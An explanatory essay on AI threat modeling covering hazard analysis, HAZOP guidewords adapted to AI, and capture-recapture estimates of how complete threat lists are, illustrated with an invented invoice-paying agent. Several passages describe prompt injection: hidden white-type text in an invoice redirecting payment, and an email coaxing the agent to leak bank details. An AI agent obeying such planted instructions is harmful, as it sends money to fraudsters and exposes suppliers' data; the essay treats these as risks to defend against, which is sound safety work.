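# Structured hazard identification, language-model brainstorming and expert judgment in AI threat modeling

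## What does it mean to list the threats to an AI system?

Threat modeling means working out in advance how a system could cause or suffer harm, so that the people responsible for it can act in time. The term comes from computer security. Engineers in chemical plants, aviation and nuclear power do much the same work and call it hazard analysis. Both begin with a list of what could go wrong. For an AI system, people make that list in three main ways. They can follow a safety engineering method that prescribes the questions to ask about each part of the system, have a language model write the list from a description of the system, or ask experts what worries them.

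### Losses, hazards, causes and threats

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, starts from losses. A loss is unacceptable damage to something the system's stakeholders value, such as lives, property or reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant is a hazard, even though it might hurt nobody in favorable conditions. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearby city, but they can prevent the release.

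Beginners tend to confuse hazards with their causes. They might list "brake failure" as a hazard, for example, when the hazard is that the vehicle gets too close to something and brake failure is only one possible cause. Listing a cause as the hazard makes the other causes easier to miss.

A threat is a way in which harm could come about, by accident or by someone's deliberate act. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses the word only for security, where an undesirable event compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The wider sense suits list-making better, because a company that pays the wrong account loses the same money whether the cause was a smudged digit or a fraudster. Threats also far outnumber hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to start combining hazards once they have more than about seven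 to ten, but each hazard may arise in dozens of ways.

### Finding a threat and judging it

The textbook chapter *Hazards Identification* lists four questions for chemical engineers to ask about every process in a plant: what the hazards are, what can go wrong and how, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A list of threats answers the first two. International standards also separate identifying risks from assessing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual sequence as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and likelihood and severity are not estimated until the analysis stage.

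If a team lists a threat but underrates it, a colleague can still see the threat and object to the rating. A threat that nobody lists gets no safeguard and no rating that a colleague could question.

A list of hazards can omit something as ordinary as an open drain. In 1996 the Acetylene Services Company (ASCO), which made and bottled flammable gas in New Jersey, carried out a hazard analysis that missed the danger of a drain that emptied a water line into a wooden shed. Workers used to leave the drain open on winter nights to keep the line from freezing. Regulations required the company to update the analysis in 2001, but it did not. On January 25, 2005, acetylene flowed backward through the water line, past a valve that should have stopped it, and collected in the shed, where the hot surface of a heater most likely ignited it. The explosion killed three workers, according to CSB's *Explosion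 at ASCO* (2006), the bulletin of the federal board that investigated. IChemE's *Key lessons from incidents* (2021), a safety leaflet from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, uses the case to teach that an overlooked hazard leaves the whole risk assessment incomplete.

An old list can also be misleading if it is short. In *Hazard identification* (2022), Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, warns against assuming that there are no hazards because an earlier study identified none. The study may have been poor, or the facility may have changed since.

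### What belongs to the system

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent based on a language model into three parts. The model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, in a loop of planning, acting and observing. The harness may stop at checkpoints where a person has to approve the next step. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to tools, memory and outside services.

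Tools increase the harm a model can do. A model on its own can produce unsafe text. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that the same model with tools can read files, call other programs and trigger later actions. The data an agent reads is also part of the system, because it can change what the agent does.

An AI system also includes people. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. Their system includes the developers who instruct and oversee the agent, the checks its code must pass, the monitoring, and the company policies that configure all of these. Some of the dangers they name, such as reviewers who come to trust the agent's code too readily or policies that drift over time, would never show up in a test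 of the model alone. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and are prone to do, and give less systematic attention to the setting in which people use them.

Where an analyst draws a system's boundary can greatly change which threats they list. Leveson and Thomas describe an incident on the coast of Washington state, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed, and someone listing threats to the car alone would have had no reason to consider ferries.

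Leveson and Thomas recommend including in the system whatever its designers have some control over, which still leaves room for judgment. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different systems and identify different hazards.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose that a company uses a language-model agent to handle its suppliers' bills. For each bill the agent works through four steps:

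1. It opens a new message in a shared mailbox and reads the attached invoice.
2. It extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the purchase order number.
3. It looks up the purchase order, the company's own record of what it agreed to buy, and checks the invoice against it.
4. It schedules the payment if the amount is $10,000 or less. Above that limit it passes the invoice to a clerk, who approves or refuses.

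The purchase orders, the supplier records and the agent's standing instructions come from inside the company, but anyone who knows the address can send emails and attachments.

The example is invented, but products much like it are on sale. Microsoft's *Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox and processes emails with PDF attachments. According to Microsoft's *FAQs Payables Agent*, it acts as a user with limited access, under built-in instructions that its users cannot see. *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*, a page from the user group Dynamics Communities, explains that a recent version also matches invoices to purchase orders.

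The next example is an accident. A repair firm sends a bill for $98.00 with a faint decimal point, and the agent reads it as $9,800. The open purchase order covers up to $20,000 of repairs over the year, so the bill passes the check in step 3. The amount is under the limit, so the clerk never sees the bill. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording among the ways language models are unreliable, and misreading a figure is closely related to both.

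A fraudster could also attack the system by sending an invoice with an instruction, in white type on the white page, to pay into a new bank account. A person will not notice the line, but the model processes it like any other text. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, the security organization OWASP ranks this kind of manipulation, which it calls "agent goal hijack", first among its ten risks for AI agents. The clerk may not catch even the large cases. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes an OWASP scenario in which a poisoned invoice leads a finance assistant to recommend an urgent payment to the attacker's bank, and adds that most users approve what an agent recommends, especially when it comes with a convincing rationale. Microsoft notes that if vendors cannot write to the monitored mailbox, employees see the invoices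 first and can look for fraud.

### Why AI makes the list hard to write

A language model has no equivalent of a chemical plant's drawing, which shows what each pipe should carry and in which direction. Its behavior comes from training, and no engineer wrote down what it should do with a faint decimal point. Methods that look for departures from a design are therefore hard to apply, which is one reason Carlucci and colleagues did not choose the guideword study. Failure rates don't help much either. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software, as Khlaaf explains, fails systematically, because of something in its design. If an analyst tests one smudged invoice and the agent reads it correctly, that result is little evidence that it will read the next one correctly.

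The difficulty is smaller for the invoice agent than for the model inside it. The company can state the agent's purpose, which is to pay the right supplier the right amount, and to do so only once. It can therefore list departures from that purpose, even if nobody can say which quirk of the model would produce them.

A general-purpose model lacks even this much. People use it to write code, draft contracts and discuss their symptoms, and Khlaaf argues that without a defined range of operating conditions, the number of applications makes its risks intractable to evaluate. She proposes borrowing a practice from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the conditions in which a car should behave properly. Defining the use this way narrows the problem a good deal, but doesn't solve it for an agent that accepts email from anyone, because strangers still choose what the agent reads.

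Older industries can also check a list of threats against their past accidents, but AI has few to check against. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, depend on voluntary reports, so they may hold the events that drew the most attention rather than the most probable or most severe ones. A catastrophic loss of human control over AI has no precedent. Even plentiful records have limits. NOPSEMA tells oil and gas operators to treat a recorded incident as one example from a vast range of possible incidents, most of which may never occur.

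### Three ways of making the list

A structured method fixes in advance which parts of the system a team examines and what it asks about each. The best-known is the guideword study, or HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which the team combines prompts such as NO, MORE or OTHER THAN with each element of the design. For the invoice agent, "amount" with MORE gives an overpayment, "payment" with NO gives an unpaid supplier who stops delivering, and "bank account" with OTHER THAN gives money sent to a stranger. The last of these covers the white-type attack even if nobody has thought of white type, but the team still has to work out what could send the money to the wrong account.

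A language model can write a list of threats in minutes. Someone pastes in a description of the agent and asks what could go wrong. The answer might include hidden instructions in a PDF, the same invoice paid twice, bank details leaked to an outsider, and something as vague as "regulatory non-compliance". The tool that produces the list can also go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to such tools, and one of the hazards it identifies is a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

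Unstructured expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people, alone or in a workshop, with no set order of questions. A payables manager might recall a caller who posed as a supplier and asked to change the account number. A security engineer would probably raise the hidden instructions. The clerk might mention that everyone approves invoices in batches at the end of the month, a kind of detail that no system description contains. NOPSEMA favors groups because few individuals have expertise on all hazards, and discussion brings up hazards that even a well-informed person overlooks.

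The three methods overlap. A guideword study also brings experts together, and a language model can fill in a guideword table. The methods differ in how the next question arises. The procedure supplies it in a structured study, while in an open workshop it usually follows from what the last person said.

Three tests allow a comparison between threat lists. Recall is the share of the real threats that a list contains, and precision is the share of the listed items that are real threats. Recall is especially hard to estimate because nobody has the complete set of threats. The third test is whether the omissions are concentrated in one kind of threat. Two lists for the invoice agent might each miss a fifth of the threats, with one missing some of every kind and the other missing all those that involve the clerk. A company using the second list will spend its money on filtering PDFs while the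 batch approvals continue.

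## How can anyone tell how complete a list of hazards is?

A company that has listed twenty threats to its invoice agent can't tell from the list whether it missed five more or fifty. Analysts can only estimate how complete the list is, for example by comparing it with another team's list or a record of accidents. Engineers were slow to study the question. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, called completeness a necessity in any hazard identification but noted that there had been no theoretical framework for discussing it. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, wrote that critics often called safety analyses incomplete without a sound basis, because so few researchers had evaluated the methods.

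### Reliability, coverage and validity

Suokas proposed three measures, having already tried them out on HAZOP and one other method in a dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985). Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, write them as fractions, which come to this:

- Reliability = hazards that one team found / hazards that all the teams found between them
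- Coverage = hazards that a method found / all the known hazards of the kinds it searches for
- Validity = hazards in accident reports that a method found / all the hazards in accident reports

Suppose two teams study the invoice agent. Team A applies guidewords to the payment data and lists 12 threats. Team B interviews the staff and lists 10. Six threats are on both lists, so there are 16 different threats in total. Team A listed 12 of the 16, a reliability of 75%, and Team B listed 10, a reliability of 63%. The four threats that only Team B found all concern the clerk's habits, which guidewords for payment data don't address. Team A therefore listed all 12 threats within its method's scope, a coverage of 12 out of 12. If the company's records show five causes of past payment errors and Team A listed four of them, Team A's validity is 80%.

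Coverage, reliability and validity are all forms of recall, but each uses a different stand-in for the full set of threats. Coverage leaves out whatever the method never searches for. That is fair when comparing methods, but 100% coverage should not reassure a company that relies on Team A alone. Reliability leaves out hazards that every team missed. Validity uses the most independent stand-in, but Caseley and colleagues point out that a system can reach the end of its life before accidents have revealed all its hazards. Validity is barely usable for AI systems because so few accidents have been recorded.

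None of the three measures precision, and a team can even raise its reliability by padding its list. If Team A added 20 worthless items, it would have 32 of the 36 total items, and its reliability would rise from 75% to 89%.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Biologists had the same problem when counting fish. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised a solution in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln independently devised it in 1930 for waterfowl. In this method, called capture-recapture, the biologist catches some animals, tags and releases them, and later makes a second catch. If half of the second catch have tags, the tagged animals are probably about half of the population. Webster and Kemp note that the method applies to any search for a finite number of items by two or more people.

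For hazards, one list serves as the tagging and the other as the second catch. Let N be the unknown total, N1 and N2 the lengths of the two lists, and N12 the number of hazards on both. List 1 contains a share N12 / N2 of the hazards on list 2. If the makers of list 1 were as good at finding those hazards as at finding any others, that is also the share of all hazards that they found, which is N1 / N. Therefore:

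N1 / N = N12 / N2, which gives N = N1 × N2 / N12

For the two teams studying the invoice agent, N is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16 threats, so both missed an estimated four. The estimated number missed also equals (N1 − N12) × (N2 − N12) / N12, so it rises with the number of items unique to each list and falls with the number they share.

The formula divides by zero if the lists share no items. For small counts, statisticians often use Chapman's version, (N1 + 1)(N2 + 1) / (N12 + 1) − 1, which gives 19.4 here.

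Software engineers took up the method in the early 1990s. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts, Eick and colleagues treated the defects that each inspector found in a document as one capture. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) write in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* that predicting how many defects remain can help a team decide whether to stop inspecting, but that few studies had compared the prediction with the actual number. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes a known tendency for estimates to be far too high or far too low, which makes it hard to know when to trust a particular one.

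### Two contractors with the same requirement

Caseley and colleagues had a rare chance to try this on real hazard lists. Two contractors were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and each kept a hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the competition, and a different auditor compared them at the end without seeing the earlier results.

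| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on Contractor 1's log | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on Contractor 2's log | 33 | 41 |
| On both logs | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one log | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missing from both | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimated recall, Contractor 1 and Contractor 2 | 67% and 49% | 85% and 88% |

The midpoint figures exclude some optional enhancements that the ministry later abandoned. With those included, the estimate was 83.6. Even if every assumption behind the midpoint estimate holds, chance alone gives it a 95% interval of about 56 to 78, by the usual variance formula.

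The improvement may reflect a maturing process, as Caseley and colleagues think, but the auditor also changed between the two dates. Some of the 13 extra matches could come from the second auditor being more willing to call two hazards the same. The contractors were also designing different products, and a hazard that exists in only one design can't appear on the other contractor's log except by mistake. The formula counts its absence as an oversight, which raises the estimate.

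Effort and skill probably explain little of the difference between the logs. The contractors spent 344 and 350 hours on three closely related tasks, their key analysts stayed throughout, and the ministry's assessor judged both teams competent. Both used HAZOP with checklists and experience from similar projects. Their similar approaches make the comparison fairer, but could also lead both teams to miss the same hazards.

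Whatever the estimate was worth, the comparison had a direct use. The ministry told the winning contractor about hazards it might have omitted.

### When are two hazards the same?

Tagged fish can be identified by their tags, but the auditors had only the wording of each hazard to judge which descriptions matched. Some pairs were nearly identical, with both logs describing the same function operating "inadvertently". Others took more thought. One contractor wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". The auditors counted these as a match, although a high noise level could also give away a position to the enemy, which is a different hazard from harm to an operator's hearing.

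Matching was hardest when one entry corresponded to several. Contractor 1 had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, where Contractor 2 had only "Human error". An auditor could count that as three matches, one or none. Some entries appeared on only one list, such as excessive vibration on Contractor 1's and inadequate ventilation on Contractor 2's.

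Missed matches make the estimate too high, and false matches make it too low. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7, and the estimated number missing from both logs would have risen from about one to nearly four. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* explains that ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem with missed matches, because laboratory errors create "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again, making the population look larger than it is.

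The effect can be much larger. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two structured workshops on a service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, which produced lists of 61 and 72 risks. When two researchers independently judged which risks matched, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then added a category for partial matches, such as "Unaware of patient transport needs" on one list and a general failure to identify special requirements on the other. Counting each partial match as half, they estimated a total of 190 risks. On the same data, counting partial matches in full would give about 150, and ignoring them nearly 260.

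A precise rule makes it easier to decide whether two entries describe the same hazard. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents find bugs in software, counts two bug reports as the same if fixing the underlying cause of either would also fix the other. A language model applied this rule to pairs that had passed an automatic filter, and in each of five runs it found 65 or 66 of the 67 matches that experts had confirmed, with at most one false match. Hazard analysts could similarly ask whether a safeguard against either hazard would also protect against the other. This would probably work less well, because a bug report comes with a file and line numbers, while a hazard entry may be as vague as "Human error".

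### Easy hazards and hard ones

Even with perfect matching, capture-recapture works only if a hazard's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. But some hazards are obvious to everybody and others to almost nobody, so a hazard on one list is more likely to be on the other.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each of two teams, working separately, finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average they get these results:

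| | Hazards | On each list | On both lists | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 41 | 41 |

The estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or 61. The teams have found 59 hazards between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had actually missed 41.

The teams didn't copy from each other, and they can't tell from the three numbers they have (50, 50 and 41) that their estimate is too low. In general, if any given hazard is as likely to be on one list as on the other, the estimate is p² / (p² + v) of the true total, where p is the average chance of detection and v is the variance of that chance across hazards. Here p is 0.5 and v is 0.16, which gives 0.61. The estimate is right only when every hazard is equally likely to be detected (v = 0), which no analyst should expect.

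The estimate can also be too high. If one team found 90% of the hazards that the other found hard, and 10% of those the other found easy, the lists would share only nine items and the estimate would be 278. Two lists therefore look very incomplete when they complement each other well, and look complete when they miss the same hazards.

The two workshops at the warfarin service shared some blind spots. They had different participants but used the same facilitators and the same diagram of the work, which covered only what the service directly controlled. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither list included hygiene or the safe handling of needles, even though the clinic takes blood samples. So the estimate of 190 might still be too low, though it is far above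 what either workshop found.

Records have the same weakness when they come from related sources. *Data quality in population-based cancer registration* warns that capture-recapture makes a cancer registry look more complete than it is if the two sources depend on each other, as death certificates and post-mortem reports do.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured how wrong such estimates can be. Theodoro replayed AI agents' actions on a test system that kept a true count, while the software relays carrying two of its logs crashed and restarted together. The 95% interval calculated from those two logs alone contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the state in which the actions had left the system, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the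 277 runs. Another 23 runs had been excluded because of faults in the data. In separate simulations where the estimate failed, its output gave no warning.

More elaborate statistics don't solve this problem. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that every estimate of this type needs an assumption, which no data can test, about how the items on the lists relate to those missing from every list. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give very different totals. The paper recommends publishing no estimate if analysts can't defend an assumption for their data.

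### Two lists from language models

A company can easily ask a language model twice for threats to the invoice agent and compare the answers. If each list has 20 items and they share 16, the estimated total is 25, and the company already has 24 of them. Stopping there would be a mistake, because both lists came from the same training and the same system description. If the description doesn't mention that the clerk approves invoices in batches, both lists will probably lack the threat this creates.

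*PROBE* estimates the size of this effect for software bugs. Paina and colleagues ran one model nine times and compared its findings with those of other models. The other models caught 5% of the known bugs that the first model never found and 87% of those it found in all nine runs. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. Bugs that are easy for one model are also easy for the others, so switching to another company's model gives less independence than one might hope. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test on 95 known security flaws, one pass from each of four models found 68 flaws, while four passes of the best model found 65.

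A low estimate from two model-written lists is therefore weak evidence of completeness. A high estimate is more informative if the matching is sound and the items are real, because two lists from one model that barely overlap show that the model could list many more hazards. The company would get a better estimate by pairing the model's list with one from a source likely to miss different hazards, such as interviews with the clerk or a record of past payment errors.

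A different kind of estimate uses the items that turn up only once. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes, and I. J. Good later published it. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program is given huge numbers of generated inputs to expose errors. The chance that the next input will reveal something new is roughly the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far. If the company sent a model 100 requests for one threat each, and eight threats came up exactly once, the next request would have about an 8% chance of producing a new threat.

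Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*, discuss a similar adjustment for tests in which engineers watch people use a device and note each error that could hurt someone. When many errors have occurred only once, the adjustment lowers the estimated chance of detecting an error, which raises the estimated total number of errors. They caution that using a single average chance for all errors overstates completeness, the same problem that arises when some hazards are easier to find than others.

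These estimates cover only what a given source could produce. The guarantee in *STADS* covers only errors in the fuzzer's search space. Likewise, if a hundred requests to a model stop yielding new threats, the company has learned only that this model would produce few others in response to this prompt. New threats may also never stop appearing. Paina and colleagues found that the bugs from repeated runs fit a statistical model with a stable core of frequent findings and an infinite pool of rare ones, in which case there is no finite total to estimate.

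### What a reference list can prove

Most tests of language models avoid estimation. Researchers take a list that experts have made, or piece one together from experts' work, and count how much of it the model finds. This can show that the model missed something. If the experts listed the clerk's batch approvals and that threat is real, a model that didn't list it has missed it, however long its list is.

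The recall figure is only as reliable as the reference list, though. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares language models with the security company Snyk's own scanner. The scanner scores 100% on every type of flaw because its findings define the reference list. A panel of experts would also score 100% on a list they had written themselves. Reference lists contain errors too. Paina and colleagues checked a sample of 100 bugs from theirs by hand and rejected 12.

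An incomplete reference list distorts precision the most. The list in *PROBE* consists of 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug on the list, which would ordinarily suggest that over nine in ten were false alarms. Paina and colleagues then had a panel of other models try to trigger each bug in a sample of the findings. The panel confirmed as real 84% of the sampled findings that weren't on the list. A human grader who didn't know the panel's verdicts agreed with it in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

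An item missing from an expert list may be a mistake, or it may be something the experts overlooked or thought too minor to mention. Someone has to examine it to find out. Paina and colleagues used the rate at which maintainers were still fixing old bugs to estimate that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten years, roughly three to four times as many as the reference list contains. A tool that found exactly those bugs, with no false alarms, would score a precision of at most 34% against the list.

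## How does a guideword study work, and how is it adapted to AI?

In a guideword study, or HAZOP, a team asks how each part of a system could depart from what its designers intended. Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) developed the method in the 1960s for large plants that ran continuously. It works much better for an AI system with a narrow task, such as copying bank details from an invoice, than for a general-purpose language model.

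### From a phenol plant to an international standard

In the 1960s ICI was building bigger plants and struggling to run them. Crawley (2018) recalls in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that one plant took about three years to reach full capacity and that ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. Crawley traces HAZOP to 1964, when ICI applied method study, a technique for questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. According to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months to look for possible deviations and their consequences. ICI tried the finished method on a boiler plant in 1968.

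Outsiders learned of the method in 1974, when Lawley, one of the ICI engineers who had developed it, published "Operability Studies and Hazard Analysis" and the Institution of Chemical Engineers began offering courses with ICI tutors. The first course came shortly after the disaster at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and filled up. Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser, later wrote the first book on the subject. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a standard, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) lists uses outside chemistry, including software, medical devices, office procedures and draft contracts.

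### The procedure

A study needs a trained leader, preferably a recorder, and specialists from several disciplines. For the invoice agent, the specialists might be the engineer who built it, the payables manager, a security engineer and the clerk. Crawley advises leaders to stimulate discussion without supplying answers, even when they have seen the same problem elsewhere, because being given answers can demotivate the team. A good leader notices when someone raises an eyebrow or slightly shakes their head, and asks that person to speak. Mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and when it does, the leader should stop, even halfway through a part.

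The study leader splits the system into parts small enough for the team to say what each one should do. A part can be a length of pipe, a step in a procedure or a clause in a contract. The standard recommends smaller parts where the system is complex or the risk is high.

The team states the design intent for each part. IEC defines design intent as the "designer's desired, or specified range of behaviour". The team breaks each intent into elements, which the 2016 edition calls properties. One useful pattern has three elements: an input from some source, an activity performed on it, and an output to some destination.

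The standard gives seven basic guidewords as examples, and four more for time and sequence. A team can add its own, but only before the examination starts.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| NO or NOT | Nothing that the design intends happens | The agent schedules no payment |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | It pays too much |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | It pays too little |
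| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens too | It pays the invoice and also the reminder for it |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | It pays one of two invoices in the same PDF |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | It pays out a refund that the supplier owes the company |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | It pays a different supplier |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | It pays weeks before the due date |
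| LATE | Too late by the clock | It pays after the due date |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | It schedules the payment before checking the purchase order |
| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | It asks for the clerk's approval after the money has gone |

The team can take one element at a time and apply each guideword to it, or take one guideword at a time and apply it to each element. In principle, both orders should give the same results.

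For each deviation that makes sense, the team records the possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes a version for nuclear plants in which the team considers the consequences first and looks for causes only if an accident could follow. The meeting is not mainly for designing remedies. Crawley complains that some companies treat the study as a necessary evil and then overlook the actions.

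### One part of the invoice agent

Take the part "take the bank details from the invoice". Its design intent might be that the agent copies the account number and bank code from the attached invoice, exactly as the supplier printed them, and passes them to the payment step. The elements are the invoice (input), the copying (activity) and the bank details (output). A worksheet could include these rows:

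| Element and guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details: NO | The agent finds no account number | The supplier left off a page | The supplier goes unpaid, or the agent makes up a number | None | Stop and ask the clerk |
| Bank details: MORE | It finds two accounts | The supplier has one for dollars and one for euros | The payment goes to the wrong one | None | Ask the clerk to choose |
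| Bank details: LESS | It drops a digit | Poor scan | The payment fails or reaches a stranger | The bank rejects most malformed numbers | Compare with the supplier record |
| Bank details: PART OF | It copies the account number but not the bank code | The code is in the page footer | The agent adds a code from another invoice, and the money goes to the wrong bank | None | Reject incomplete details |
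| Copying: AS WELL AS | It copies the details and also obeys text in the invoice as an instruction | A fraudster hid a line in white type | Money goes to the fraudster | The clerk reviews payments above $10,000 | Let this step fill in two fields and do nothing else |
| Copying: REVERSE | It sends bank details out instead of taking them in | An email asks it to "confirm the details you hold" | A fraudster learns suppliers' account numbers | None, if the agent can send email | Remove its permission to send email |
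| Bank details: OTHER THAN | It takes another party's details | A fraudster copied a real invoice and changed the account | Money goes to the fraudster | The clerk reviews payments above $10,000 | Compare with the supplier record, and phone the supplier about any change |
| Invoice: LATE | It reads the invoice months after it arrived | The email sat in a spam folder | The supplier has closed the account, and the payment fails | The bank returns the money | Check old invoices with the supplier |

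The AS WELL AS action is not enough by itself, because a hidden line could still cause the model to put the fraudster's account number in one of the two permitted fields. The comparison with the supplier record, which the team wrote down under OTHER THAN, would catch that.

### What the grid contributes and what the team contributes

The elements and guidewords form a grid, and the team has to consider each cell that the leader has not ruled out. This raises questions that would probably never come up in ordinary conversation. For example, hardly anyone would ask unprompted what the reverse of copying bank details is, but asking leads the team to consider an agent that gives the details away.

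The team still has to supply the answers, though. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the first edition of the standard, describes deviations as "triggering devices" that stimulate the team to imagine causes and consequences. If nobody on the team knows that a language model may follow instructions in a document it reads, they might list only stray digits from the next line in the AS WELL AS row, and the worksheet would look just as complete.

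An accident investigation that Crawley recounts shows how guidewords and expertise both contribute. A water tank on an offshore platform had collapsed, and the investigators had tested and rejected one explanation after another. They then ran a HAZOP on the drawings. After one guideword, a team member said that if the slope of the vent line let liquid collect at its end, a vacuum could form and the tank would collapse. The guideword prompted the idea, but it also required an understanding of vent lines. The team also knew that the tank had collapsed, and Crawley thinks that a HAZOP before the accident would probably have missed the problem.

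Identifying a deviation can still be useful when the team misses some of its causes. Suppose the team lists only "typing error by the supplier" as a cause in the OTHER THAN row. If it decides to compare every account number with the supplier record, that check will also stop a fraudster nobody considered. This works only if the safeguard acts on the deviation itself. Asking suppliers to proofread their invoices would not stop the fraud.

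### The arithmetic of effort

The agent's work has four steps, but the second, extracting the data, is worth dividing into three parts: the supplier and purchase order number, the amount, and the bank details. That makes six parts. With three elements each and the seven basic guidewords, the team has this many deviations to consider:

6 × 3 × 7 = 126

At five minutes each, the 126 deviations would take 10.5 hours, or four sessions of up to three hours. A team of five would spend more than 50 person-hours. Adding the four guidewords for time and sequence raises the number of deviations to 198 and the meeting time to 16.5 hours. That is reasonable for a system that pays out money every day, but the number of deviations grows quickly as analysts add detail. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this as a combinatorial explosion.

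Software studies can be larger still. Teikari describes a study of a Korean system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The engineers replaced single guidewords with longer phrases suited to software, such as "Below minimum range" and "Unexpected input signal". They applied 20 of these phrases to each of 19 software modules, which made 380 questions about one hazard, the system failing to send a shutdown signal when it should. One of the phrases, "Within range, but wrong", would suit the invoice agent well because it describes the misread $98.00 repair bill.

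Leaders can reduce the work by striking out meaningless combinations in advance. Crawley writes that in the 1980s many leaders had little training and applied every guideword to every parameter, one after another. Teams grew so used to this that they objected when a leader left something out for good reason. Crawley prefers that the leader prepare a grid beforehand, after studying the process and its past accidents. But a leader in a hurry could easily strike out "copying: REVERSE" as nonsense.

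### New guidewords for AI

The guidewords MORE and LESS suit pressures and flows. Several researchers have proposed guidewords that fit machine learning better, or new ways of using the old ones. The three proposals below include worked illustrations or small pilots, but no comparison with ordinary HAZOP or any other method.

The most elaborate is HILLS, which Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presented in 2022. It is for physical systems that contain machine-learning components, and it divides the analysis into three levels:

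- The system level covers users, hardware and the flow of data.
- The lifecycle level covers how developers make the model, including collecting data, labeling it and choosing settings.
- The inner level covers the model's own layers, or blocks of layers if it is large.

Some old guidewords get new meanings. LESS, for example, refers to an amount of data instead of a volume of liquid. Qi and colleagues also add WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, INCAPABLE (for data that nobody can label) and PERTURBED (for data that an attacker has altered).

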